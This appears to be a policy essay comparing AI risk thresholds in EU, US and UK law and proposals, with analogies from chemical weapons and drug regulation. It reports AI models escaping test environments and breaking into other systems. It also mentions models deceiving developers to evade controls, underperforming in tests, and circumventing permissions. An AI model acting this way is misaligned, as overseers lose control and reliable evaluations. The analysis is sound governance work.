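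These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on advanced models, more than a year before the most context-based part of the Act takes effect.

### The most advanced models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to SAIG, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, audio, images or video. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

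Reaching the training-compute line creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the stricter class. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding that its model has reached the line, but can argue that the model's characteristics make it safe. The Commission can also put a model below the line in the stricter class, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Some of these concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results. Others concern its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could therefore qualify partly because many companies use it.

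The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this definition compares models with each other and doesn't refer to any particular dangerous skill, the most advanced model would qualify even if every leading model were harmless. A slightly older model might not meet the definition even if it shared the leading models' ability to help build a weapon, though the compute presumption would probably cover it. The advantage is that legislators don't have to rewrite the definition each time models improve.

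A model in this class is still allowed, but its provider has to evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks.

### What the Code of Practice adds

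The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, providers should identify systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable.

The analysis covers capability, context and effects. Providers have to consider what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They also consider which tools it can use, how closely people supervise it, how many users it has, and how many attackers might want to misuse it. They then estimate the probability and severity of harm. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Code's list of capabilities includes automating AI research.

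A provider decides which risks are acceptable by setting "risk tiers" for each of four main dangers: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must normally define the tiers by capability and can add estimates of risk or other measures. It should develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The Code requires companies to set thresholds but lets them choose where, so OpenAI could reuse its High and Critical thresholds for biological weapons in a document written for regulators. METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the Code, but warned that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. However, the Commission can challenge a company's choices, which no outsider could do when the frameworks were purely voluntary.

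The Code also contains incident triggers. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. A report may lead to an investigation, but it doesn't automatically take the model off the market.

### The gap for models still in testing

The Commission's first big enforcement cases may depend on whether the Act applied at all. In the summer of 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission then asked both companies for information on outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

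Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. If the Commission finds violations, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

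The argument that the tests fall outside the Act depends on the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents apply to companies that place a model on the market. A company that never meant to sell the model could argue it never had those duties.

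OpenAI has some basis for this argument. Its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. But Andrš warns that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

According to SAIG, the exclusion for purely internal uses covers only those that don't affect third parties, and breaking into another company clearly affects one. Pistillo argues that the Act can also cover AI systems that a company supplies to its own staff, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system. On this reading, the Act exempts a system only if the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research.

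But even Pistillo's reading may not cover the Hugging Face case. Pistillo distinguishes using a model inside a company from testing it beforehand, and considers the testing arguably outside the Act. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but it defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

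The Commission has another way to cover a company's tests if the company later sells the model. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, so duties that cover a model's whole life could apply to tests done before the sale. Suppose a company tests two equally capable models, and each breaks into a hospital's network and does the same damage. The company later releases the first model and scraps the second. The Commission could argue that its rules covered the first test, but it would have a harder time arguing that they covered the second.

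The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar later incidents may not be reportable. OpenAI did disclose the incident to the Commission's AI Office, but a regulator that depends on such disclosures could easily miss the next one.

The research exemption has a sensible purpose. Researchers often have to test a model on dangerous tasks to find out what it can do, and requiring full compliance before any test would delay the evidence that regulators want. But a model that can get onto the internet on its own could affect the public before anyone sells it or puts it to use, and the exemption doesn't account for this. One solution would be to exempt a test only while the model is securely contained. A capability threshold would also help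 if it applied during development, because a company would need strong containment as soon as a model could hack well, whether or not the company planned to sell it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Later training counts towards the total, so if a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

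The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller company with an equally capable model has fewer duties. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is and mainly shows whether a company can afford the paperwork.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

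- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition resembles an outcome threshold. It uses a marginal-risk baseline, since it excludes information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models. Rival models don't count towards that baseline, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous advice by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

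California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't ban models that pose a catastrophic risk. The law uses compute and revenue to determine which companies have this duty and harm to determine which risks they must consider, but the companies choose the capability thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales would be $300 million.

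SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company doesn't release. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But its incident triggers are narrower. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which apparently injured nobody, would not qualify. It might count under another clause, about models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

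New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. This would have been a legally binding risk threshold, although the bill didn't define how much risk was unreasonable. A developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power.

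Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of this with California's approach, including its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue, and 50 deaths or serious injuries. The amendments also removed the prohibition. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

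Illinois has gone further on outside checks. According to Huxiu's analysis, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act expressly covers development and requires annual third-party audits, though its main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model.

| Law | Where the line is | Type | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | Effects | Ban |
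| AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose on a legal list | Context | Safety duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Capability, with compute as a proxy | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting |
| SB 53, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Compute and company size | A published framework and risk assessments |
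| SB 53, loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Observed effect | A report to the state |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to SB 53 | Compute and company size | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting |

### Who should be able to stop a model?

Neither California nor New York can block a model just because it is too dangerous. Several proposals from late 2026 would give the US government that power, but they differ on what the government would have to prove.

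In September, US senators were negotiating a bill that would create a "duty of care" for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care sets no fixed threshold for capability or risk. The steps considered reasonable can change as models and safeguards improve, so the rule is flexible, but a company may not know in advance whether it has done enough.

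In June, Anthropic also called for the government to have the power to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

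This threshold is effects-based and very demanding. In August, OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. Under the leaked draft, the same uncertainty would count in the company's favour, since the government would have to prove the danger. The word "imminent" is a further obstacle. A terrorist group might need years to make a biological weapon with help from a downloaded model. The catastrophe might therefore not be imminent when the developer published the weights, and nobody could recall them once it was.

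Involving a court protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons. But a law could keep the court's role and lower the standard, for instance by letting a judge order a short delay on credible evidence of a dangerous capability.

An unsigned American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government set the thresholds itself. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside AI companies would check that the safeguards matched each model's risk.

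The proposal takes its hazard levels from rules for nuclear sites and biology laboratories, neither of which considers capability alone. US nuclear hazard categories depend on how far the consequences of an accident could spread, before counting most protective systems. Biosafety levels depend on both the germ and what is being done with it, so growing large amounts of a virus may call for more protection than examining a small sample. A similar scale for AI could require stronger safeguards for an agent with access to a power grid than for the same model in a chat window. Agreeing on the levels in six months would be hard because so little data connects AI test results to harm.

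Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes "graduated boundaries" for AI that does AI research, with tighter limits as the systems become more capable and autonomous. For other dangerous capabilities, it recommends laws that give governments authority in advance, first to demand information or extra safeguards and then, if necessary, to restrict a developer's access to computing power.

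The paper calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities in one heading, but its summary proposes an evidence-based conversation about whether to prohibit them. Microsoft is firmer about context. It would give every AI agent an identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions it needs for its task, with controls outside the model to enforce them. For systems whose actions could have serious consequences, it wants an external brake that can pause or shut them down.

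A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This is a capability threshold that triggers a ban regardless of context or safeguards. To enforce it, officials would have to act before anyone finished building superintelligence, relying on earlier signs such as abilities in AI research.

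British legislators have looked more closely at what happens inside companies. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI, including the lack of defined harms, acceptable risks and a power to stop dangerous AI. The committee also lists controls on training and internal use, including enforceable containment, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A law that covered internal use and containment would apply to a model in testing even if its developer never planned to sell it.

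## Which approach works for systems nobody foresaw?

The AI Act is a poor fit for models that are still being tested, probably because legislators were thinking mainly about models that companies sell. A threshold generalises if it catches kinds of dangerous system that its drafters did not foresee. Four kinds of system are good test cases: specialised biological design tools, small models trained to match large ones, models that improve after release, and large teams of AI agents. All four exist, but none fits the assumption behind many early rules that one company trains, tests and releases one enormous model.

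### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But it is convenient, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute thresholds also leave out most small organisations. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 1,000 of them running at full speed for a year. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting newer chips to reach it would cost about $7 million.

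Because compute is a rough measure, they would attach only light duties to it, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Capability thresholds would then determine which safeguards the model needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. If a company has to register a model that turns out to be harmless, it has done some unnecessary paperwork.

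This deals with false alarms but not with misses. A model below the line never reaches the second stage, so it may never get the test that would reveal the danger. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) made the best-known case against relying on compute. Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Heim and Koessler replied that the essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They are right that a filter doesn't have to measure danger precisely. But Hooker's objection is stronger for unforeseen systems, because better second-stage tests can't help with a model that never reaches them.

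According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if dangerous models require large, monitored computer clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition because a developer could spread one training run across many small clusters and go well over the threshold without anyone noticing. Governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but that would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

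A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company whose research arm Hooker led, suggests that governments consider dynamic thresholds, which change over time. Suppose the threshold is always a tenth of the largest training run so far. When the largest run grows from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations, the threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A new model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would now fall below the threshold, even if it could do everything that made last year's models dangerous.

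### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences. Scientists use them to design medicines and vaccines, but some of the tools can also predict which mutations would help a virus evade the immune system. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes these tools as a different "threat surface" from language models.

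Researchers have counted more than 1,100 AI biological tools released since 2019. An assessment of 57 leading tools, summarised in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, flagged almost half of them, rating 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up).

Compute thresholds could easily miss systems nobody foresaw. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, it is an open question how well compute predicts what biological tools can do. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to solve this by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. This helped only because someone had already thought of biological tools, so it did nothing for the next unexpected kind of model.

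Many capability thresholds could also miss unforeseen systems. For example, a threshold for helping novices make known weapons wouldn't catch a tool that only experts can operate, even if it helped them design something worse than any known virus. A threshold based on the dangerous function itself, such as predicting how a virus could evade immunity, would apply to any kind of model. But somebody has to run the test, and the safety frameworks of large AI companies don't bind a university laboratory that publishes a tool.

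RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (December 2026) proposes an "if-then" framework that links specific hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and policy responses, including actions policymakers can take to prepare before a tool reaches a threshold. In an invented example, if a tool can reliably predict a dangerous class of mutations, then its developer must check users' identities before giving them access. RAND argues that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to particular advances in this way, and that current rules can't respond to new hazards in anything close to real time.

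RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that about 25 experts who met in Paris in 2025 strongly favoured frameworks tying concrete triggers to responses chosen in advance. Deciding early saves time and makes it harder to explain a warning away later. But an if-then rule covers only the capabilities someone has listed as triggers. RAND's planned observatory would help people keep that list up to date by automatically searching for new tools and sending worrying ones to experts.

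A tool may also become dangerous only in combination with something else. Most biological tools are hard to operate, which keeps untrained people from misusing them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents built on seven leading language models could remove this barrier, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Many scored at or near 80% when asked to choose a tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also operate the two tools in the study, though few did so consistently. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help.

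These agents were far from reliable at designing weapons, but they could do much of what a beginner would struggle with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that such combinations may have capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test either part alone. A language model and a biological tool could each pass a separate test even if they would fail when tested together.

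Testing every combination of agents and tools isn't practical. Seven agents and 57 tools make 399 pairs, and if each agent can use two tools at once, there are 11,172 combinations. A context-based threshold avoids some of this work. For example, a company could require extra checks whenever an agent gets access to a high-risk biological tool or an automated laboratory, without predicting exactly what the agent would do there. This doesn't help when people download an agent and a tool and combine them on their own computers.

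### Small models that match large ones

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can give a small model much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that distillation separates a model's abilities from the training run that first produced them.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem. An explanatory passage counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer would have to include the operations a large model performs when it generates training data for a small one. On the most natural reading, the developer wouldn't have to include the far larger number of operations used to train the large model.

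*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measured how quickly small models are catching up, using test results for more than 5,000 open models. The model size needed to reach one modest benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, though some models may have been tuned to do well on these benchmarks. Size isn't the same as training compute, since a developer can train a small model for a very long time, but it matters for misuse because people can run small models on ordinary equipment.

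Puri also estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, basing each on a real case. Ten older Nvidia chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would have been enough for any of them. Models small enough to run on these chips might not work well enough for the campaigns to succeed, and these harms are mostly less severe than the catastrophes covered by safety frameworks.

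Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because a limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop ordinary work. Puri found that ordinary tasks, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system, took more computing power than the campaigns did.

A capability threshold handles small models much better, since a dangerous score is equally worrying at any size. The problem is finding the models to test. A regulator can track ten large developers, but thousands of people can adapt a small model, and many have no safety team. Context-based thresholds do worse here, because nobody supervises a model running on a criminal's laptop.

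### Models that improve after release

After release, users can apply the same methods that testers use to bring out a model's abilities, such as better tools, larger budgets and further training. If these methods improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶.

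Some of these improvements involve further training, and a regulator could add the compute it uses to the total. This would usually change the total very little, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A bigger gap is the extra computing power applied when a system is used. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared compute thresholds from the EU, the US and Britain and found that none covered it.

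*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold including compute at the time of use would depend on both the model and how people use it. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a quick question and above it when it works on a problem for a week. Extra compute at the time of use also helps only up to a point. A GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power, so multiplying training compute by compute at the time of use would overstate the danger.

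Capability thresholds can catch these improvements only if developers repeat their tests. Heim and Koessler recommend testing improved models periodically, since repeating every test after every small change would be too burdensome. A developer could also retest whenever an important new tool appears or the price of computing falls below a set level.

For models that run on a company's servers, a context-based threshold can trigger a response sooner. The company knows when a customer connects a model to new tools or starts spending 50 times as much on each task, and it can require a check then. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI in use, and found that the technology for 15 of them was already in commercial products. Those ratings assume a fairly cooperative company. None of the 20 was adequate against a powerful state running a model for itself. Monitoring individual requests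 also intrudes on customers' privacy much more than recording the size of a training run.

### Large teams of agents

There is less evidence about large teams of agents, but they create a clear problem for thresholds that apply to one model at a time. Suppose a company lets each of its 2,000 AI agents spend $500 a day without approval. Together they could spend $1 million a day. If they all act on the same false information, a mistake that would be trivial for one agent could be very expensive.

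The agents may also divide up a harmful job so that no single part looks suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots because warning signs may be spread across many tool calls, programs and pieces of data. Evaluators can also miss what agents do together. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents in some of its cyber tests. Those tests are better evidence about a team than tests of Astra alone, but they don't show what 10,000 agents could do.

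A context-based threshold could limit the number of agents working together, their combined budget or their access to shared systems. It would apply even if nobody had predicted the particular failure. But any number would be somewhat arbitrary. A limit of 1,000 agents, for example, would restrict a harmless team of 1,200 but not a dangerous team of 900.

Incident triggers are more useful here than they are for biological weapons. A large team performs many actions, so errors may show up in the records before they cause a disaster, and the operator can stop the team. This wouldn't work for a team that hides its errors or does all its damage within minutes.

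| Unforeseen system | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Context-based threshold | Effects-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool | Often misses it | Works if it names the dangerous function and someone tests for it | Works for supervised access to tools and laboratories | A risk estimate could include it, but an incident would come too late |
| Small model that matches a large one | Usually misses it | Works if someone finds and tests the model | Fails once people run it privately | Can count common frauds, but seldom trace them to a model |
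| Model improved after release | Misses most improvements | Works only with repeated tests | Works for new tools and larger budgets on hosted models | Works only if someone updates the estimate or notices an incident |
| Large team of agents | Misses the size of the team | Works if evaluators test the whole team | Works through limits on numbers and shared permissions | Works best for frequent, reversible errors |

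Risk thresholds are in principle the most general, since a limit on expected deaths applies to anything that kills people. But a risk model omits systems nobody foresaw, so their estimated risk is effectively zero.

### Chemical weapons

Older laws have also had to cover dangers nobody foresaw. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with new weapons by combining a general rule with three lists, called schedules, of particular toxic chemicals and their ingredients. States must declare certain activities involving these chemicals, and international inspectors check the declarations.

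The general rule, known as the general purpose criterion, is part of the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon, listed or not, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the lists because water companies need it, but using it to choke people in Syria still violated the treaty.

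The general rule also covered Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret. None was on the treaty's lists in March 2018, when attackers used one to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, but the treaty already banned it as a weapon. Member states agreed in 2019 to add Novichoks to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020.

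Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent. The treaty's inspection body found that it was structurally similar to the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list itself. The general rule covered this agent, even though a list written with its family of poisons in mind did not.

But the general rule did not prevent either attack. Routine declarations and inspections rely heavily on the lists, because inspectors need to know what to look for. Purpose is also much harder to prove than a chemical's identity, and in both cases the clearest evidence came after the poisoning. The lists make checking possible, and the general rule prevents a state from claiming that anything unlisted is allowed.

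The general purpose criterion considers both capability (whether a chemical can kill or injure) and context (its purpose and quantity). It can apply before anyone is harmed. Applying it to AI would be harder because quantity is weaker evidence of purpose. A tonne of nerve agent has no plausible peaceful use, but a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory might run the same biological tool equally often.

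### New drugs

When a drug law lists banned substances, chemists know exactly what is illegal and can design products that fall outside the list. After Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, sellers moved on to substitutes such as naphyrone, which Britain banned that July.

The United States had tried a broader rule in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act, which lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug intended for human consumption like a listed one if it is sufficiently similar. Courts have generally required both a "substantially similar" chemical structure and a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended. This covers small changes to a known molecule. It is less suited to synthetic cannabinoids, many of which affect people somewhat like cannabis but have very different structures.

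Similarity is also a matter of judgement. Scientists disagreed about whether one drug's structure was similar enough, and in 1992 a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over it because the law was too vague as applied to that drug. In 2015 the Supreme Court made prosecutions harder by ruling that the government must prove a defendant knew either that the drug was controlled or which features made it an analogue.

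Britain dropped the structure test. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of almost any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", meaning one that changes people's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Legislators exempted the familiar products they wanted to allow (alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, medicines and ordinary food) instead of listing every dangerous one.

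The Home Office reviewed the law in 2018 and found that it had largely ended open sales. More than 300 retailers had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and use had fallen among the general population. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and use of synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. New substances kept appearing, though more slowly. The law can't fully explain the slowdown, since the number of new drugs detected each year was falling across Europe too.

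Deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. A threshold can therefore cover new products very well and still do little to protect the people at greatest risk.

Enforcement also had problems. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because the gas is used as a medicine and seemed to be exempt. The Court of Appeal later rejected that defence for canisters sold for recreation. Britain has also kept adding drugs to its older lists, partly because the 2016 law doesn't generally punish possession. Like the chemical weapons treaty, British drug law now uses a broad rule to cover new products and specific lists to control known ones more strictly.

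The 2016 law is closer to a capability threshold than to an effects-based one. Prosecutors have to show what a substance can do to the brain, but they don't have to show that it has hurt anyone, so the law could cover a new drug before doctors had studied its dangers. It generalises better than the American rule because it depends on what the product does and not on how somebody made it. A threshold based on whether an AI system can design viruses that evade immunity would have the same advantage over one based on training compute, because it could apply equally to a specialised tool, a distilled model or a team of agents.

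The exemptions would be harder to copy. Britain could exempt coffee and beer by naming them, but the AI abilities that help someone design a more dangerous virus may be the same ones scientists need to design a better vaccine.

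## Which thresholds can be gamed, and by whom?

When Britain banned mephedrone, sellers switched to drugs that the ban didn't cover. An AI company can often get around a threshold more easily, because it writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results itself. Users can get around thresholds too, and a model's own behaviour can make a test misleading. In each case, gaming a threshold means getting a better result without making the system safer. It doesn't have to be deliberate, since people who hope for a certain answer may stop looking once they find it.

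Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues largely agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. The statement averaged 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, the second-highest score of 98 statements. The highest score, 1.56, was for making thresholds verifiable by outsiders, and the lowest, −1.43, was for letting AI companies alone set them.

| Threshold | What a developer can do | What a user can do | How the model's behaviour can mislead |
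|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Stop training just below the line | Add computing power after release | No obvious way |
| Capability | Test too little, interpret vague wording generously or redraw the line | Combine models that each pass alone | It does worse in tests than in real use |
| Context-based | Disclaim the risky purpose | Lie about who they are or what they want | It gets around its permissions |
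| Risk | Choose favourable assumptions or a favourable baseline | Hide misuse, so that estimates are too low | Low test scores make the estimate too low |
| Incident trigger | Avoid looking for incidents or reporting them | Hide that they used AI | It causes harm where nobody is monitoring it |

### Why a company might not declare a crossing

The more a company would lose if its model crossed a threshold, the more reason it has to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds would have needed much stronger security, enough to stop states from stealing it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing AI development or doing something almost as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have badly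 damaged the company. Karnofsky also expected little public benefit, because other companies would have kept developing AI.

Karnofsky described heavy pressure to find that models lacked the abilities in question or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI, list this pressure among the company's reasons for rewriting its policy, and they largely accept those reasons. They think openly dropping the commitment to pause was better than keeping one that Anthropic would not follow.

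The argument is persuasive about the incentive but less persuasive about the remedy. If crossing a threshold has no serious consequences, nobody has a reason to hide it, but the threshold also provides little protection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, endorses another commentator's reply that if a company can't trust itself to measure abilities that might force it to pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. Mowshowitz calls this a graceful failure because Anthropic noticed the problem. Another remedy would be to keep the consequences and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

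Companies sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold despite the incentive not to. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra the day after reaching that conclusion, even though this meant pausing some internal work on the model. But OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a Critical model with good enough safeguards, so declaring a crossing did not mean giving up the product. The case suggests that companies are more likely to admit a crossing when they can see a way to respond that is not too burdensome.

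### Testing too little

A company can miss a dangerous ability without falsifying anything. Suppose a model would score 100 on a test if testers tried as hard as a determined attacker, and the threshold is 60. The testers use a smaller budget, older tools, fewer attempts, stricter marking and less experienced people. If each choice lowers the score by 10%, the model scores 59 (100 × 0.9⁵) and falls below the threshold. An outsider might find each choice reasonable.

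Rules about when to test can also leave room for gaming. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model, which could mean a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of other improvements. A company could try to avoid testing by splitting a ninefold increase into two threefold steps, but the second step would still trigger an assessment because Anthropic measured from the last fully assessed model, not the last release.

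Vague wording gives a company more freedom to interpret its thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic training, which could mean raising their success rate by a fifth or tripling it. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy decided what unintentionally ambiguous wording meant. At OpenAI, test results and the "holistic judgment" of an internal safety group both inform the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model stays below preset marks on automated tests, the group can decide that no further action is needed.

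Judgement is useful, for example when experts notice that a high score came from memorised answers. A precise threshold leaves less room than judgement for generous interpretation, but it also gives developers an exact target. Experts in the survey broadly agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer that knew the questions on a biology test could remove the facts it tests from a model and leave equally dangerous ones in place. It could stay below a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴.

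The best countermeasure is for outsiders to write their own tests and keep the questions private. The surveyed experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to AI companies (0.79) for checking whether a system has crossed a threshold. But outside testers need good access to do much, and the company usually decides how much they get. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation if the company thinks a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

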